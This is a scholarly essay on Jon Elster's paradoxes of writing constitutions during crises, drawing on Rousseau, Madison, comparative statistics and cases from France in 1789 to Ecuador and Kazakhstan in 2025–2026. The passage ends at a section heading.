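# Constitution-making in crises and the paradox of founding in emergencies

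## Why the time for writing a constitution tends to be the wrong time

A constitution is the basic law of a state, and typically sets out how the branches of government share power, who may vote and hold office, what rights people have, and how later generations may change any of this. Many countries write theirs during or just after a war, a revolution, an economic collapse or the fall of a regime. But the writers mostly want the text to last, which would seem to call for calm, time and some distance from the quarrels of the day.

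The political theorist Jon Elster argued in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995) that new constitutions almost always follow a crisis of some sort. He held that a crisis is a bad setting for writing a constitution, but that without one the work tends not to get done at all. Elster drew his cases only from Europe and North America because he did not think he knew the history of other regions well enough to interpret it.

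### What a constitution is, and who writes one

Elster gives three criteria for distinguishing a constitution from other law. Its laws may be collectively called "the constitution", deal with more fundamental matters than other laws, or be harder to amend than ordinary legislation. These criteria usually pick out the same text, but not always. When Elster wrote, New Zealand had laws that carried the name and dealt with fundamental matters, but parliament could change them like any other statute. Israel had no single document called the constitution, because its politicians could not agree after 1948 on whether to have one. Some wanted the stability, while others feared a rigid text in the hands of a reactionary supreme court. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, instead passed separate "basic laws" over the following decades, covering matters such as the government, the army and the judiciary.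 Legislators could not amend most of these laws during a state of emergency.

Few rules do more than electoral law to decide who governs, yet in 1995 the French and Hungarian constitutions did not specify the electoral system at all, while some others did so in detail. Elster therefore treats electoral laws almost on a par with constitutional provisions. Otherwise, he wants to explain the adoption of a written document called the constitution, which excludes Britain because it relies on unwritten conventions.

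The framers, the people who draft and adopt a constitution, vary from case to case. Many sit in a constituent assembly, a body chosen to write or adopt a constitution. The Federal Convention that met in Philadelphia in 1787 had no other function, but in Eastern Europe after 1989 the constituent assemblies were also the ordinary legislatures. Sometimes an executive or a foreign power dominates the process. Charles de Gaulle imposed his constitution on France in 1958 under the threat of a military rebellion. The Allies supervised the new constitutions of Germany, Italy and Japan after the Second World War, though the West German framers resisted some of their instructions.

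### Interest, passion and reason

Who writes a constitution matters because framers have different motives. Elster sorts these into interest, passion and reason, a scheme he takes from the French moralists of the seventeenth century onwards.

*The Political Psychology of Constitution-Making* (Elster, 2015) defines interest as the pursuit of advantage for something smaller than the whole community. Interest can be personal. The Czech framers of 1992 barred any prosecution of a member of parliament without parliament's consent, in effect using the constitution to escape traffic penalties. More often the interest belongs to a group, such as a political party that wants a favorable electoral system or a small state that wants as many senators as a large one. It can also belong to an institution. The parliaments that wrote the Polish constitution of 1921 and the French constitution of 1946 did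 their best to strengthen parliament and weaken the executive.

Passions are emotions such as anger, fear and enthusiasm, which are usually sudden and set off by an event. The 1995 essay also counts standing passions, such as a majority's lasting hostility to a minority, but the 2015 paper calls these prejudices and treats them separately.

In this scheme, reason is an impartial concern for the public good or for individual rights. It must be impartial over time as well as between groups, because a constitution should not reflect only the values of the generation that wrote it. Reason also requires well-grounded beliefs about what a given institution will do. Framers who reason well can still disagree, for example if one fears tyranny most and another fears anarchy.

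These motives are hard to tell apart from the outside, because framers have every incentive to present interest as reason. Large parties say that majority voting produces stable government, while small parties say that proportional representation is more democratic. Elster thinks that talk of the public good cannot all be a disguise, because if nobody were ever moved by the public interest, nobody would gain anything by appealing to it. Some framers have also plainly acted against their own advantage. After the fall of Communism in Czechoslovakia, Václav Havel and his advisers wrote the electoral law for the constituent assembly. Majority voting would have let their movement sweep the elections, but they chose a proportional system so that other political groups, including the Communists, would have seats.

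### The two paradoxes

Elster's first paradox is that constitutions tend to be called for in conditions that make them hard to write well. When legislators trade votes on ordinary laws, the result may be tolerable because each group represented gets some of what it most wants. But a constitution mainly governs people who are not yet born and have no delegates to bargain for them. Somebody still has to consider them, so constitution-making needs to rely on impartial argument more than ordinary lawmaking does.

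Elster lists eight kinds of circumstance that set off constitution-making, from economic crisis to liberation from colonial rule, and few of them are peaceful. Turbulence harms the process in two ways. It stirs up passion, which crowds out reason. It also lets framers use what Elster calls extra-political resources, which are means of pressure that exist independently of the assembly, such as troops, crowds and foreign powers. A framer who can threaten the others with an army has less need to persuade them. These problems are separate, so even a calm assembly could end up bargaining under threat.

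Elster's second paradox is that the will to make major constitutional change is usually absent without an impending crisis. He draws on bargaining theory, quoting the economist John Cross's point that if it made no difference when people agreed, it would make no difference whether they agreed at all. If the existing institutions work passably, each party can hold out for better terms at little risk, and the talks can go on until people lose interest. Elster's examples are Canada after 1982 and Poland after 1992, where efforts at constitutional reform made no real progress because nobody urgently needed them to succeed. He acknowledges Sweden as an exception, since it adopted a new constitution in 1974 under entirely undramatic circumstances, after a process that took almost two decades.

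Together, the paradoxes leave a would-be reformer to choose between calm times, when conditions are good but a decision is unlikely, and a crisis, which will produce a decision under bad conditions. Even the obvious compromises are hard to carry out. Elster suggests, for example, that a constitution should take effect only some time after its adoption, so that framers have less reason to write it for their immediate advantage, but he concedes that countries in crisis can rarely wait that long.

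Crisis makes a decision more likely but a good decision less likely, which is a dilemma rather than a paradox in the logical sense. The dilemma is worse the more closely these two effects are linked, and Elster's view of that link seems to have hardened over time. In the 1995 essay, people agree mostly because the situation is urgent, so framers could, at least in principle, be under pressure and still think clearly. By 2015 Elster was arguing that only strong passions can generate the political will for constitution-making, and that strong passions tend to undermine rational belief. If that is right, the passions needed to start the process also damage it, and no procedure could fully separate the two effects.

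In the 2015 paper, Elster is more cautious about results. He describes a strong tendency for the process to be flawed, but only a weaker one for the resulting constitution to be flawed. He also remarks that a constitution with flaws that come from interest may still be better than none.

### Peter sober and Peter drunk

The first paradox is also a problem for a popular justification of constitutions as precommitment, a way of binding oneself in advance against choices one expects to make badly later. The standard illustration is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens but knew that their song would lure him to his death, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore any later pleas for release. Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, explains that Ulysses's earlier judgment deserves to win because he is lucid when he gives the order and expects to be out of his mind when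 it applies. Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, describes the traditional view of precommitment in much the same way, as a decision made calmly to prevent decisions made in passion.

In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, the legal and political theorist Stephen Holmes (1988) describes constitutions as chains that Peter sober puts on Peter drunk. He wanted to explain how a country that bases its laws on consent can let a text from two centuries ago limit what people may consent to today. This is easier to explain if the text represents the people's own sober judgment.

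The image is much older than Holmes. David Brewer, in *The Nation's Safeguard* (1893), called constitutions rules "prescribed by Philip sober to control Philip drunk". Brewer, a US Supreme Court justice, was speaking to New York lawyers soon after a bloody strike at a Pennsylvania steel mill, and he wanted strong courts to protect property from popular majorities. He also stated the assumption the image depends on: "Constitutions are generally, and ought always to be, formed in times free from excitement."

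Elster accepts the "ought" but disputes the "generally". If framers usually work in a crisis, there is no particular reason to think they are the sober ones. His example is the French constitution of 1791, whose framers were not known for their sobriety and included neither a second chamber nor judicial review, two of the main devices for restraining a majority in the grip of passion. Standing passions create a similar difficulty, since framers usually share the prejudices of their society. Bulgaria's constitution might have protected the Turkish-speaking Muslim minority from the ethnic Bulgarian majority, but that majority controlled the drafting in 1990–1991 and adopted some of the most illiberal provisions in the new constitutions of Eastern Europe. Elster allows that outsiders can sometimes help. Pressure from the Council of Europe, for example, removed illiberal clauses from the first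 Romanian draft.

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates in the original story know which Ulysses to trust. They can tell easily because everyone knows when the singing starts, but a country in the middle of a revolution has no such marker.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects to the analogy for a different reason. As Kis presents the argument, Ulysses is one man who is lucid at one time and deranged at another, whereas a political community is many people who disagree in good faith. If a later majority rejects what the framers decided, opinion has shifted, which is not evidence that anyone has gone mad. Waldron's objection would hold even if every framer had been calm, while Elster's narrower objection depends on when constitutions are in fact written.

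Part of the precommitment idea may survive both objections. Holmes also argued that people cannot decide anything together until they have settled how to decide, so even fully rational people have reason to fix a procedure and make it hard to change. Waldron replies that this is not strictly precommitment, because it does not aim to rule out any particular decision. Kis answers that some procedures are more likely than others to permit correct decisions, and that a community can sensibly bind itself to a better one without assuming that it will be less rational later. This argument seems to me to remove only some of the need for clear-headed framers, since somebody still has to recognize the better procedure, possibly in the middle of a crisis.

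### Rousseau and Madison on danger

Two eighteenth-century writers had already taken opposite sides on whether danger is bad for a founding. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), held that a people receiving new laws must enjoy "peace and plenty", and that without them every other favorable condition is useless. His first reason is that a state is weak while it is being organized. He compares it to a battalion that is still forming up, which is easiest to destroy then because everyone is thinking about their own position and nobody about the enemy. War, famine or revolt at that moment will bring the state down.

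Rousseau knew that many governments had begun in such conditions, but he thought these governments destroyed the state. Usurpers bring about troubled times, or wait for them, in order to pass laws "under cover of the public terror" that the people would never accept in cold blood. He therefore considered the choice of moment one of the surest ways to tell a lawgiver from a tyrant. Two chapters earlier, though, he had allowed for exceptions. Civil war can renew a state, as he believed had happened in Sparta under Lycurgus, in Rome after the expulsion of its kings, and in Holland and Switzerland. He considered such cases rare and said that they could not happen twice to the same people.

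James Madison argued in *The Federalist 49* (1788) that danger had helped Americans succeed in writing constitutions. The essay appeared under the pseudonym Publius during the campaign to ratify the US Constitution, and most scholars attribute it to Madison. He was responding to Thomas Jefferson's proposal that any two of the three branches of government, each by a two-thirds vote, could call a convention to alter the constitution or correct breaches of it. Madison agreed that the people should be able to decide on "great and extraordinary occasions", but he thought such experiments were "of too ticklish a nature to be unnecessarily multiplied". Americans had written their existing constitutions amid a danger that "repressed the passions most unfriendly to order and concord". They had also trusted their patriotic leaders, shared a resentment of the old government, and not yet split into parties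 over the changes. Madison expected future conventions to meet in more ordinary times, without these advantages, and to be dominated by party spirit.

Madison's remark about danger is part of an argument against frequent conventions, made in defense of a constitution he had helped write, and not a considered theory of crises. Even so, it seriously challenges Elster's first paradox. On Madison's account, faction flourishes in calm times, and a shared threat makes people put it aside. The confidence, ardor and indignation he describes are still passions in Elster's sense, but they unite people.

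Madison also disagreed with Rousseau less than it seems, since both thought that danger lowers resistance to a new constitution. Madison was glad of what this had allowed Americans to agree on, while Rousseau worried about who else might take advantage of it. Madison's own description gives some support to that worry. He says that enthusiasm for the leaders "stifled the ordinary diversity of opinions on great national questions", and people in that state would find it hard to notice if they had trusted the wrong leaders.

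## How crises start constitution-making, and how often

Both of Elster's paradoxes depend on a factual claim, that new constitutions usually follow a crisis. In the 1995 essay Elster supported it with eight kinds of circumstance that had led countries to write constitutions:

- Social and economic crisis, as in France in 1789, when the royal finances were in a shambles and the last harvest had been disastrous.
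- Revolution, as in Germany in 1848.
- The collapse of a regime, as in Greece after its dictatorship fell in the 1970s.
- Fear that a regime will collapse, as in France in 1958, when the army threatened to rebel.
- Defeat in war, as in Japan after 1945.
- Reconstruction after a war, as in France in 1946.
- The creation of a new state, as in Czechoslovakia after the First World War.
- Liberation from colonial rule, as in the United States after 1776.

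France in 1789 is not listed under revolution because, Elster argues, the constitution-making came first. The king called the Estates General, an assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners, to raise revenue. The meeting turned into a general attack on privilege, and the writing of a constitution grew into a political revolution.

Elster also lists the American Constitution of 1787 under social and economic crisis, although he concedes that the economy was prosperous. Many Americans believed that partisan, short-sighted state legislatures were governing badly, and blamed them for paper money, cancelled debts and confiscated property. Elster thinks that what people believed matters more than whether they were right when explaining why they acted. That is reasonable, but it makes "crisis" a very broad term. In most countries at most times, somebody prominent thinks that things are going badly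 wrong, and a historian who already knows that a constitution followed can easily find such a person.

New states are a special case because they need a basic law even without a crisis. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) found in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* that most states founded after 1789 wrote a constitution within their first year. States that already existed in 1789 waited another 85 years on average. Elster's second paradox is mainly about countries that could carry on with the working institutions they already have.

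### Why constitutions come in waves

Elster counts at least seven waves of constitution-making since the late eighteenth century. He considers some of the clustering a coincidence, such as the American Constitution of 1787 being followed by the French and Polish ones in 1791. But the two world wars and the end of the colonial empires each left many countries needing a constitution at about the same time.

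The remaining waves are chain reactions, in which an event in one country changes what people elsewhere think is possible. Sometimes the event serves as a model, as the French revolution of 1848 did for the Germans. It can also change people's estimate of a risk. In 1989 Poland's Communist government and the opposition negotiated a transition at the Round Table Talks. The opposition's Bronisław Geremek rejected completely free elections there as too radical for the Soviets to accept. But the Soviet Union did not intervene in Poland, so the Hungarians concluded that it was less likely to intervene in Hungary. The Czechoslovaks later drew the same conclusion about their own country after the Soviets did not intervene in East Germany. The Polish talks also gave the other countries a format to copy.

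Elster, in *Constitutionalism in Eastern Europe* (1991), adds a less well-known chain of events that began in Romania, where the regime's brutal treatment of the Hungarian minority drove people to the Hungarian border. Hungary began admitting them in June 1989, found this expensive, and asked the United Nations for money. The aid came on condition that Hungary sign the UN refugee convention, which was incompatible with its agreement to hand back East Germans who had crossed borders illegally. Hungary therefore let East German refugees leave for Austria, and the exodus helped bring down the East German regime. Czechoslovakia's regime fell soon afterwards, and then Romania's. Elster says one can argue for this account of 1989 but hardly prove it.

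In Elster's chain reactions, a triggering event such as a revolution spreads from country to country, and each country then writes a constitution because of its own upheaval. Latin America, which he left out, offers a possible counterexample. Elkins and colleagues report that Hugo Chávez credited Colombia's 1991 constitution as an inspiration, and that Colombia's reform may have given him the idea for Venezuela's 1999 constitution.

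They also tested statistically for contagion, using the constitutional histories of independent states from 1789 to 2006. Each new constitution adopted by an immediate neighbor in the previous five years raised a country's yearly risk of replacing its own by about 12 percent, after accounting for wars, coups and other shocks. The number of new constitutions worldwide did not raise the risk. These results fit spread between neighbors better than a global trend, although neighbors may also share shocks that the model leaves out.

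### Half of new constitutions, compared with what?

Elster started from constitutions and looked back for their causes, so his method cannot show how many crises passed without producing one. His sample was also small and regional. Negretto, in *Replacing and Amending Constitutions* (2012), counts 194 constitutions in 18 Latin American countries since independence, or 10.7 per country, compared with 3.2 per country in Western Europe. Regime transitions explain most of the Latin American changes of the late 1970s and early 1980s. As the new democracies became stable, changes more often followed a constitutional crisis or a shift in party strength, such as when an established party declined and a new leader emerged. A party's decline is often ordinary politics, so the Latin American record fits Elster's claim less well than the European one.

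Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount (2009) found in *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?* that about half of the new constitutions in their global sample came within three years of a military conflict, an economic or domestic crisis, a change of regime or territory, or a coup. They conclude that crises often come first, but that scholars probably underestimate how much constitution-making happens without one. Their examples of the latter include the Soviet constitutions of 1936 and 1977 and the Chinese constitution of 1982, which seem to have followed the arrival of new leaders.

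The three-year window excludes some constitutions that clearly resulted from an upheaval. Augusto Pinochet's 1980 constitution for Chile, for example, came seven years after the coup that brought him to power. The window also includes constitutions that had nothing to do with the event before them, and their number is easy to underestimate.

Suppose a country has the same probability p of a crisis each year, independent of other years. The chance of three years without a crisis is (1 − p)³, so the chance of at least one in the three years before a randomly chosen year is 1 − (1 − p)³. That is 27 percent if p is 0.1, and 49 percent if p is 0.2. In the second case, about half of all constitutions would follow a crisis within three years even if crises had no effect on constitution-making.

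The same reasoning gives the size of the effect. Let c be the share of years that fall within three years after a crisis. If half of all constitutions are written in those years, constitutions would be (1 − c)/c times as frequent then as at other times.

| Yearly chance of a crisis (p) | Share of years that follow one within three years (c) | Frequency of new constitutions after a crisis, relative to other years |
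|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14% | 6.0 times |
| 0.1 | 27% | 2.7 times |
| 0.2 | 49% | 1.05 times |

So whether "half" means that crises matter enormously or hardly at all depends on p, which depends on how bad things must get before a researcher calls them a crisis. *Coups and Economic Crises* (Bjørnskov 2022) used data on more than 1,200 onsets of economic crisis worldwide between 1950 and 2019. If these were spread over 150 to 200 countries, roughly one country-year in ten had an onset, before counting any wars or coups. With a definition that loose, p could easily approach 0.2.

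However, real crises tend to hit the same countries repeatedly, so they are not independent, and other countries have more quiet years. If half of all countries had a 0.4 chance of a crisis each year and the other half had none, the average would still be 0.2, but only 39 percent of years would follow a crisis instead of 49 percent.

The best available comparison comes from Elkins and colleagues, who recorded 571 constitutional replacements in 12,454 country-years. That is 4.6 percent a year, or a chance of about 13 percent in any three years. Constitutions were replaced within three years of roughly half of all transitions towards democracy and a third of transitions towards authoritarian rule. If those figures also count constitutions adopted in the three years before a transition, the fair baseline is about 25 percent, which is still lower than both.

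*Coups and Constitutional Change* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2022) finds that 42 percent of successful coup plotters began writing a new constitution within three years. Elkins and colleagues link 42 of the 89 foreign occupations in their data to a new constitution. Coups and occupations clearly make a new constitution more likely than in an ordinary three-year period, but the old one survives about half the time.

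Part of the gap may be due to differences between countries rather than to the events themselves. States whose regimes change often also replace their constitutions often, and might do so even in quieter years. Elkins and colleagues tried to separate these effects by controlling for factors such as wealth, ethnic divisions and how easily the old constitution could be amended. With these controls, a coup still more than doubled the risk of replacement, and defeat in war raised it by about half. Gains and losses of territory had no clear effect. Neither did a move towards democracy, probably in part because such moves often come with other upheavals already included in the model.

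The figure of one half is uncertain. The 2007 paper attributes about half of all replacements to the three years around a regime transition alone. The 2009 paper also reaches about half, but with a much longer list of events, which should cover more replacements. Different definitions may explain this. Researchers also disagree on what counts as a new constitution. Elkins and colleagues count 29 in the Dominican Republic, the most of any country, while Negretto counts 13.

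On balance, Elster was right that crises make constitution-making more likely, but "almost always" looks too strong outside his own sample.

### Why calm countries put it off

The second paradox also needs an explanation of why people who could agree on a better constitution in calm times do not do so. Elster quotes the Canadian political scientist Peter Russell, who wrote that "a country must have a sense that its back is to the wall" before its leaders and people will accommodate their differences. Cross's axiom from bargaining theory suggests why, since it implies that people settle only if delay leaves them worse off.

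A party to constitutional talks might have an offer that it values at 50 and expect to get 60 after another year of talks. If waiting has no downside, the party should wait. Next year it may expect 65 and wait again. The other parties can reason the same way, so the talks have no natural end. But if the currency may collapse or the army may step in during that year, the risk could reduce the expected value of waiting by 20, to 40. The party then takes the 50.

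This explains why talks do not finish, while Negretto explains why politicians are reluctant to start them. A new constitution usually requires an elected assembly, a referendum or both, and nobody can be sure who will gain from the new rules. Cautious politicians therefore keep the old constitution until it benefits them very little or harms them. A crisis can help with both problems by making the existing rules look worthless and delay harmful. But the rules can lose their value without delay becoming harmful, as when a constitution decays so slowly that everyone wants to replace it but no one urgently needs to.

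Elster thinks reform stalled for lack of urgency in Canada after 1982 and Poland after 1992, but neither case fully supports this explanation. Canada's political leaders evidently had enough reason to settle, since they reached agreements in 1987 and 1992. The first lapsed when two provinces failed to approve it in time, and voters rejected the second. Poland's effort was slow but produced a new constitution in 1997, two years after Elster's essay appeared.

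Sweden took even longer. Two parliamentary commissions worked on its 1974 constitution, which replaced one from 1809. Sweden is hard to reconcile with Russell's further claim that no liberal democracy had ever achieved comprehensive constitutional change without a cataclysm, such as a revolution, a world war or the threat of imminent breakup. It fits Cross's axiom better, because the axiom allows for delay to do some harm without there being an emergency. If the harm is small, one would expect the parties to take their time, as the Swedes did.

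It is harder to find out how often calm countries try to make a constitution and give up. Datasets of constitutions contain the successes, while an attempt that ends after a few committee meetings may leave no record. Ginsburg and colleagues estimate that each year countries replace four or five constitutions, amend 10 to 15, and consider about 20 other proposals for revision. This suggests that many proposals fail, or at least take years. To test the second paradox properly, researchers would have to follow such proposals from the start and compare how many succeed in calm times and in crises.

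### Ecuador and Kazakhstan

In 2025, countries again pursued constitutional reform both in crisis and in calm. International IDEA's *Annual Review Constitution Building 2025* describes a process in Bangladesh that followed a student uprising against an authoritarian government, and one in Ghana meant to make government more effective and politics less winner-takes-all. Two other countries put constitutional proposals to a vote at about this time, and both results fit poorly with Elster's account, for opposite reasons.

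President Daniel Noboa of Ecuador tried to use a crisis to start making a new constitution. Drug gangs were extorting communities and killing politicians as they fought for territory, as Solano and Molina (2025) reported in *Voters in Ecuador's referendum reject proposal for constituent assembly*. Noboa argued that it was time to "rebuild" the country, and on 20 September 2025 he decreed a vote on whether to elect a constituent assembly. Any text the assembly wrote would take effect only if voters approved it in a later referendum. On 16 November, 61.8 percent of valid votes were against electing the assembly, according to the official count in the Consejo Nacional Electoral's *Resolución PLE-CNE-3-1-12-2025* (2025).

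Voters also rejected the three other proposals on the ballot, which would have allowed foreign military bases, ended the state's obligation to fund political parties, and shrunk the legislature. The result may therefore reflect views of Noboa as much as views of constitutions, although the assembly proposal received the least support of the four. In *The People's Verdict*, Martínez-Moscoso (2025) points to Noboa's long-running conflict with the Constitutional Court, disputes over how to manage security, and fears that people would lose fundamental rights.

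People in a crisis can also want action without wanting a new constitution, if they don't blame the existing one for their country's troubles. Many Americans in 1787 thought that bad institutions had caused their problems, so new institutions were an obvious remedy. Ecuadorians had less reason to think that a new constitution would stop the gangs, and they had already gone through three since the return to democracy in 1979.

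Kazakhstan adopted a new constitution without any collapse. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev began the process in late 2025, and the authorities published a draft in February 2026 and held a referendum on 15 March. *Kazakhstan's new constitution* (2026), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, gives the official result as 87 percent in favor on a turnout of 73 percent, but casts doubt on the turnout figure. The authorities had punished some critics of the reform and allowed only a government-linked institute to poll voters beforehand. Chatham House's *Kazakhstan referendum* (2026) reports that the changes affected 80 percent of the text and calls them the most comprehensive overhaul since the constitution's adoption in 1995. The new constitution took effect on 1 July and replaced the two-chamber parliament with a single chamber (Khassenkhanova, *Kazakhstan's new constitution enters into force*,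 2026).

Cross's axiom applies to parties who need one another's agreement, so it explains little about a case like this. Tokayev faced no legal opposition that could hold out for better terms. OSW suggests that his motive was to prepare his succession. His term ends in 2029, and the new text lets him, with parliament's consent, appoint a vice-president who would take over if he resigned or died. In their theory of why constitutions die, Elkins and colleagues give a central place to ambitious executives, who can find the existing rules intolerable without any outside shock. They cite Getúlio Vargas of Brazil, who could not run again in 1938 under the 1934 constitution and so declared it void in 1937 and replaced it. The second paradox is therefore more plausible where several groups must agree than where one person can decide.

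Mass protests shook Kazakhstan in January 2022, but that was almost four years before Tokayev began constitution-making, outside the three-year window. A defender of Elster could still place the case under "fear of regime collapse", one of the eight triggers, because OSW thinks that Tokayev started early to avoid unrest when he steps down. But his term had more than three years left, and if a ruler's worries about a distant succession count as an impending crisis, it is hard to think of a constitution that would not fit the theory.

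## What strong emotion does to the people drafting

Crises make constitution-making more likely, but the first paradox holds only if they also make it go worse. In the 2015 paper, Elster argues that they do, partly because crises nearly always come with strong passions, which make it harder to form rational beliefs. Framers who sincerely want what is best for their country can then choose badly because they are wrong about what will happen.

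This argument is mainly about sudden emotions, which usually fade. While an emotion lasts, it can change what people want, as when an angry person wants revenge. Elster does not consider this irrational in itself. But emotion also affects beliefs. People tend to believe what they hope is true and sometimes, more puzzlingly, what they fear is true. They may act before gathering the information they need. They also tend to forget that the feeling will pass, a tendency psychologists call the hot-cold empathy gap.

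### Fear, anger, enthusiasm and vanity

Elster distinguishes the calculation that leads someone to take an umbrella for fear of rain from the visceral fear that makes someone run from a snake. He expects only visceral fear to distort judgment. The two can look the same from outside, so he looks for signs of visceral fear, such as reactions out of proportion to the threat and beliefs that the evidence did not support.

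France in 1848 is one of Elster's examples. Parisian workers had brought down the monarchy in February, and on 15 May a crowd invaded the constituent assembly. The committee drafting the constitution started work four days later. Elster thinks its first report, in June, reflected a visceral fear of offering the workers too little. The workers then took up arms and the government crushed them. By the final report in August, he thinks, the committee was afraid of offering them too much. Alexis de Tocqueville, who sat on the committee, recalled that the pressure of revolutionary ideas drove even resistant members "farther than they meant to go, and sometimes even in a different direction". Still, a committee that has just watched street fighting might have sensible reasons to revise its draft.

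Anger seems to work differently from fear. Elster relies on a 2001 study by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner, in which fear made people more pessimistic and less willing to take risks, while anger did the opposite. After Iceland's banks collapsed in 2008, angry citizens demanded a new constitution as well as punishment for those responsible. But bankers had overreached in many countries, and in most of them hardly anyone blamed the constitution. Elster suspects that Icelanders linked the real flaws in their constitution to the crisis without checking whether those flaws had caused it. The outrage faded as the economy recovered.

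Enthusiasm, as Elster defines it, comes from believing that people can achieve something good for the public by acting, despite organized opposition or other obstacles. He assumes, on a hunch that Lerner shares, that it affects risk-taking as anger does. His main example is Norway in 1814, when a treaty had just transferred the country from Denmark to Sweden. Although sober observers gave independence no chance, the Norwegian framers elected a Danish prince as king and adopted the most liberal constitution in Europe. Sweden soon forced them into a union, but they kept nearly all the clauses that did not concern independence. According to Elster, historians agree that careful negotiation from the start would have gotten them much worse terms, so their wishful thinking improved the result even though it was a flaw in the process.

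Vanity is less obviously a product of crisis. Elster thinks it makes framers overrate their own work and protect it from later generations. The French framers of 1791 made their constitution almost impossible to revise. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham ridiculed them for expecting 25 million people to be satisfied forever with a text that none of them fully liked after two and a half years of wrangling.

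### The night of 4 August 1789

All of these emotions may have been at work in the French assembly on the night it abolished feudalism. *The night of August 4, 1789* (Elster 2007) describes how, in July, peasants in many parts of France attacked castles and burned the records of what they owed their lords, often because they believed that nobles were sabotaging reform in the assembly at Versailles. The historical sociologist John Markoff found personal violence in only 3 percent of the actions against lords and property damage in 53 percent, but there were enough gruesome killings to hold everyone's attention.

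The assembly initially considered repression on the evening of 3 August, and a committee returned the next evening with a text proposing it. The Vicomte de Noailles spoke first and argued for concessions instead. He proposed that everyone pay taxes according to their means, that peasants be able to buy their way out of most feudal dues, and that forced labor and personal servitude end without compensation. The Duc d'Aiguillon, one of the richest nobles in France, supported him.

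Others then offered up their own privileges or their neighbors'. *Clearing and Strengthening the Channels of Constitution Making* (Elster, 2012) recounts that when the bishop of Chartres proposed to abolish the nobility's exclusive hunting rights, the Duc du Châtelet remarked to those near him, "Ah! he takes our hunting, I'll take his tithe." The duke then proposed to abolish, with compensation, the share of the harvest that peasants paid to the church. The deputies also opened civil and military offices to all, and late in the night representatives of provinces and towns gave up their local privileges.

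Elster infers fear from how quickly the assembly went from repression to concession, and from what deputies later wrote about the danger to their castles and families. For enthusiasm he relies partly on Tocqueville, who was born in 1805 and so was not a witness, and who attributed the night to both emotions "in doses that are impossible to determine". Du Châtelet's remark is better evidence of malice, if he made it. Elster also suspects vanity, self-interest and, in some deputies, a wish to derail the revolution. One historian he cites adds that many deputies had come from a good dinner and were drunk.

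On 4 August the deputies ignored a rule they had adopted a week earlier, which required them to discuss any constitutional or legislative proposal on three separate days, a precaution familiar from the British parliament. When the Marquis de Foucauld complained two days later, some colleagues replied that nobody could waver in such sentiments, so three days of discussion would waste time. Elster sees this reply as an example of the hot-cold gap, since the deputies had adopted the rule because they knew that feelings do waver.

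It is harder to tell whether the deputies were wrong about the facts. Elster thinks they were, because concessions made under pressure usually lead to further demands. The final decrees abolished the tithe without compensation, and the socialist historian Jean Jaurès argued that the nobles hoped this would satisfy the peasants at the church's expense. Instead, the peasants saw even less reason to pay compensation for the feudal dues.

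Yet in *The two great fears of 1789* (2011), Elster describes that summer as the start of a civil war, which concessions by the elite barely averted or postponed. If so, the concessions at least partly worked. The deputies also had a week to cool down before settling the final text on 11 August, and they did not restore the old order. In a letter of 8 August, quoted by the French reference site Politika, a deputy named Pinelle, a priest from Alsace, wrote that "we abolished the entire feudal regime and attendant rights". Retreat may have been too dangerous by then, so the fact that the deputies stood by their decision does not prove that they approved of it once they were calmer. Still, there is much stronger evidence that emotion made them act quickly and generously than that it led them to the wrong decision.

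### Voting in front of Paris

Fear can also leave a deputy's judgment intact but make him vote against it. Deputies in the French assembly usually voted by standing if they were in favor and staying seated if not. If the result was in doubt, they held a roll call, which made it easier for spectators to see how each deputy had voted. In the 1995 essay, Elster reports that radical deputies insisted on roll calls, and that lists of those who had opposed radical measures circulated in Paris. Drawing on the historian Jean Egret, he concludes that many deputies spoke and voted against their convictions. He thinks fear of the crowds did much to defeat the proposals for a second chamber and an absolute royal veto in September 1789.

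The record does not establish the deputies' private opinions, but it contains some hints. In late August three radical leaders offered the moderate Jean-Joseph Mounier both the second chamber and the veto, in return for concessions such as the king giving up his right to dissolve the assembly. Mounier refused, saying he would not bargain over principles, but later historians believe he was sure of winning anyway. If they are right, either he misjudged his colleagues or some of them voted differently from how they had led him to expect.

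Deputies elected their president by secret ballot, and on 1 August they chose the moderate Jacques-Guillaume Thouret over the radical Abbé Sieyès by 406 votes to 402. This suggests that moderates did fairly well when votes were secret, although deputies might have voted differently on a constitution.

Intimidation is easier to remedy than distorted belief. A secret vote lets an intimidated deputy act on his own judgment, but it does not help one whose judgment is distorted by panic. Secrecy also helps with vanity. Madison later explained that members of the Philadelphia convention would have felt bound to defend any position they had taken in public. They did change their minds during the secret debates. In more than twenty thousand pages of French records, Elster has not found a deputy who publicly announced a change of opinion, though he allows that he may have missed some.

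But closed doors also make it easier to pursue group interests openly. The Philadelphia debates included some of the best reasoning Elster has found in any assembly, but also some of the hardest bargaining. French deputies, who debated before an audience, always claimed to be speaking for the public good. The 1995 essay therefore recommends combining secret discussion in committees with public debate in the full assembly.

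### Prejudices the framers share

Secrecy and cooling-off periods do little to counter standing passions, or prejudices. Elster defines a prejudice as an unjustified belief that members of another group are less capable or more dangerous. Framers tend to share these prejudices because the people who hold them choose the framers, usually from among themselves.

In the 1980s Bulgaria's Communist government forced its Turkish-speaking citizens to take Bulgarian names, and more than 300,000 people left for Turkey in the summer of 1989. The country's longtime leader lost power that November. The framers of the 1991 constitution banned political parties formed on ethnic or religious lines. Elster describes this as a ban on a Turkish party, and he is certain that prejudice played a part.

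In practice the ban was less effective than it looks. The Movement for Rights and Freedoms, which most Turkish voters supported, already had seats in the assembly and survived a constitutional court challenge in 1992. Prejudice may not fully explain the ban, because politicians can seek the votes of prejudiced people without sharing their views. Elster is more cautious about similar cases, taking no position on whether prejudice explains why some Baltic states denied many Russian speakers the vote or why Slovakia restricted the use of Hungarian.

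Framers can be prejudiced against people they have never met. Norway's otherwise liberal constitution of 1814 barred Jews and Jesuits from the country, although neither group lived there. Elster calls this a cold prejudice, taken from common European clichés. It long outlasted the excitement of that spring. Norway repealed the clause on Jews in 1851 and the one on Jesuits in 1956.

Prejudice is therefore weak support for the first paradox. A crisis can inflame hatred of a minority or give a majority the chance to write that hatred into law. But a calm assembly drawn from the same population would probably share the prejudice, so better timing alone would not protect the minority.

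### Writing against the last regime

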